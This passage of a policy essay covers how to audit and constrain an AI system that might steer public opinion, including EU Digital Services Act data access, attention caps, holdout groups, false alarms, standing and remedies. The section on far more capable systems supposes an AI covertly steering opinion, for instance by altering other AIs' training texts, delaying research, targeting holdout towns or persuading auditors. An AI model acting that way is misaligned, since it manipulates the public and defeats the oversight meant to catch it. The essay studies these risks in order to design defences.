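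Researchers' access to public data depends heavily on the platform. Bruns reports that X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. The Commission has since fined X €120 million, partly for failing to provide this access, as Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On* explains.

Even successful applicants must apply separately for each platform, although comparing platforms is one of the better ways to distinguish steering from real news. The platforms supply the data themselves, so researchers will have to check it against other evidence, such as advertising registers and court documents. The law also requires annual risk assessments and outside audits, but Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, caution that these don't establish whether companies keep their users safe. Auditors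 do sometimes disagree with the companies. Pornhub's auditor rejected the company's reasons for not introducing site-wide age verification and rated its protection of minors non-compliant for the second year running.

These rules are beginning to apply to AI systems. Erkul Dayanc (2026) reports in *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act* that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026, and that it must meet the additional duties by the end of December. A drafter could improve on Article 40 by naming the institutions that have access from the first day, so they don't have to apply after a suspicion arises.

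### Limits that need no proof of effect

Some rules can be checked without measuring opinion. The parties could cap the share of a channel that one system may handle, for example at a tenth of the posts that people read. An auditor could find a breach just by counting the posts each system handled. In the worked example, an editor that handled a random tenth of the posts would move average opinion by about 0.008 instead of 0.063.

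The cap she checks should apply to the share of readers' attention rather than the share of posts, because a tenth of all posts could include those of every celebrity. American broadcasting shows how much a counting rule can change what a cap allows. In 2004 Congress limited any one company's television stations to 39 percent of the country's households. For years, however, regulators counted only half of the households in areas served by UHF stations, a rule that dated from when UHF signals were weaker, so a company could reach well over half the country and stay within the limit.

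A committee can protect itself more easily by drawing lots for the order of its votes. If Ann, Ben and Cara voted sincerely, A, B and C would each win a third of the time. The result would still be arbitrary, but the chair could not choose it, and nobody would have to prove her motive. The parties could also bar the system that drafts a proposal from ranking news about it, or require every proposal to be public for a month before a vote.

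A cap keeps most people from using the best editor, even if that editor has no slant, and it doesn't stop a system so persuasive that a tenth of the channel is enough to influence the group. But structural limits like this are the only safeguards here that still work when the evidence about effects is poor, so they should apply first to the decisions that would be hardest to reverse.

### When the party checked is far more capable

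A far more capable system might steer people through a channel that no auditor has thought of. For example, it could change the texts that other AI systems train on to affect what they learn, or slightly delay some research projects and speed up others. A list of forbidden channels would not cover these. The parties could instead list the channels that the system may use to reach the public and forbid all others. An auditor would still have to detect the use of an unlisted channel, but she could then report a breach without knowing what the channel was for.

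The system could also move opinion too slowly for annual checks to detect. Detecting a shift of half a point a year would require about 157,000 people in each group after one year, but only 1,570 after ten years, when the shift would total five points. A permanent holdout could therefore detect slow steering, provided that the investigator kept comparing the groups throughout and the holdout stayed reasonably separate. Without a holdout, she would see that opinion had moved five points in ten years, but many other things could have caused the change.

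A capable system may have access to the investigator's questions and change opinions on matters they don't cover. If she asks 1,000 questions to prevent this, she can expect 50 false alarms at the 5 percent level even if the system does nothing. With a standard correction for this many questions, she needs about 120,000 people in each group to detect a one-percentage-point change in any one answer. The system could also identify the holdout towns and influence them by another route. Opinions would then shift together in both groups, and the comparison would show no effect.

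A system that could shift a country's opinion could probably also persuade a few dozen auditors that its conduct was harmless, since they read the news and use AI tools too. Several audit teams that don't share their drafts would be harder to influence than one, especially if none of them relied on the audited system for its analysis. Another team could test the auditors by secretly planting slants of known size. If the auditors found 14 out of 20, the parties could roughly estimate how many similar slants the auditors were missing. A good score would give little reassurance about kinds of steering that nobody has imagined, because the testers couldn't plant them.

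The safeguards that depend least on understanding the system seem most likely to keep working. People can draw lots with physical objects, count votes by hand, and keep document copies that the system has never been able to edit. They can also exclude it from some decisions. These measures don't prove that the system is keeping its promise elsewhere, and a party that needs such proof should not give a far more capable system access to the channels where it needs that proof.

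### False accusations

A system can fail a test by chance even when it did not steer the decision being tested. Suppose auditors check 200 decisions a year, and the system steered four of them. If their test detects 80 percent of steered decisions and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, it will produce about three correct alarms and ten false ones, so an adjudicator who treated every alarm as a breach would be wrong about three times in four.

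Frequent false alarms also weaken the system's reason to comply. Even if it never steers anyone, it has a 64 percent chance of triggering at least one alarm in 20 independent checks. If the first alarm ended the agreement, the system would probably lose the benefits whether or not it complied. Requiring a second, independent test to confirm each alarm would reduce the chance of a false alarm over the 20 checks to about 5 percent, but the auditors would then detect 64 percent of real breaches instead of 80 percent.

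The first alarm should therefore have modest consequences, such as preserving the records and starting a larger test. The system should see the evidence and have a chance to answer it. It should also be able to ask for a ruling before making a change, since an honest party may not know whether a new ranking departs from Annex B.

People can also accuse a system dishonestly. The losers of a close election have a motive to say that a machine stole it, and that claim is hard to disprove for the same reasons that steering is hard to prove. If an accusation alone could suspend the result, it would be an easy way to overturn honest elections. The adjudicator should ask for evidence of a specific departure from Annex B, not just a surprising result.

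### Who may complain

Courts usually expect complainants to show that they were harmed personally, which is difficult when the harm falls on a group. In *Gill v. Whitford* (2018), Democratic voters challenged Wisconsin's electoral map with evidence that it favoured Republicans across the state. The United States Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower court because the voters had not proved that the map harmed their votes in their own districts. The lead plaintiff lived in Madison, where his district would have been safely Democratic with or without the challenged map.

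An agreement can avoid this problem by giving every participant in a listed decision a right to the arrangement in Annex B. If the chair changes the order of votes, Ben can complain in his own name without having to prove that he would have got his way under the proper order. Benn and Lazar held that people have no claim to one collective outcome over another until the community has decided which it wants. But once the community has agreed on a procedure, its members have a claim that others follow it.

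This works well for committees and elections, but less well for a public debate with millions of participants, most of whom will never notice a departure. A public body should be able to open an investigation without waiting for a complaint. But a government that won because of the steering may control that body, so a minority needs the same power. Germany's constitution is a useful model because it lets a quarter of the members of the Bundestag ask the Constitutional Court to review a law.

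Individual complaints can still help reveal a pattern. One person's report that an assistant seemed biased about a referendum proves very little, but 500 similar reports in a week would help a regulator decide what to investigate. Operators may resist this use of complaints. X challenged the Irish media regulator's handling of user complaints in court, arguing that the regulator was exceeding its powers. The High Court rejected the challenge in October 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk's 'X' loses High Court challenge handling of complaints* (2026).

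### Whether anyone can undo the effect

The committee can easily remedy the problem by voting again, taking the proposals in order of arrival. A city can undo a default by asking every household to choose a tariff. Neither remedy requires anyone to decide what the members or households ought to want.

Opinion is harder to restore, and models differ on what happens when the steering stops. In the model behind the post-editor example, people stay partly attached to their initial opinions, so if the editor disappears, a fifth of the remaining shift fades in every round and average opinion eventually returns to 0.48. In the simulation by He and colleagues, the share of people on the AI agents' side was still 5.5 points higher at the end if the agents left after 30 of the 50 rounds, but only one point higher if they left after ten. If real people behave more like those in the second model, it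 matters a great deal that the system is switched off early, because switching it off late achieves little.

Ordering the system to push opinion back to 0.48 would make it slant people's messages towards a level that somebody had chosen, which the clause forbids. The old level also has no special authority. Some people will have changed their minds for good reasons since then, and a correction aimed at the average would push them back too.

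Romania tried a more drastic remedy in December 2024, when its Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election. The intelligence services had described a coordinated campaign on TikTok for the unexpected winner, Călin Georgescu, and the authorities barred him from the rerun in May 2025. Voters could choose again, but from a different list of candidates and after everything they had already seen and heard. The annulment also came more than a year before Goanta and Iamnitchi learned that they could not have TikTok's data on the same election.

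A remedy should therefore restore the conditions under which people decide and let them form their own opinions. The operator would return to the arrangement in Annex B, tell everyone affected what the system had done, and give the disadvantaged side a chance to reply through the same channel. If the steering affected a formal decision that the group can still reverse, the group would decide again after a fixed period. Disclosing the steering will also influence people, but openly and accurately, which the specimen clause allows. Disclosure may not change many minds, since even detailed warnings only partly offset a biased search ranking in Epstein and Robertson's experiments.

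The system should also lose whatever it gained from the breach, even if the public has come to like the result. If that penalty needed a popular vote, a successful enough campaign could prevent it. The parties should therefore fix the penalty in advance and have it take effect as soon as the adjudicator confirms the breach.
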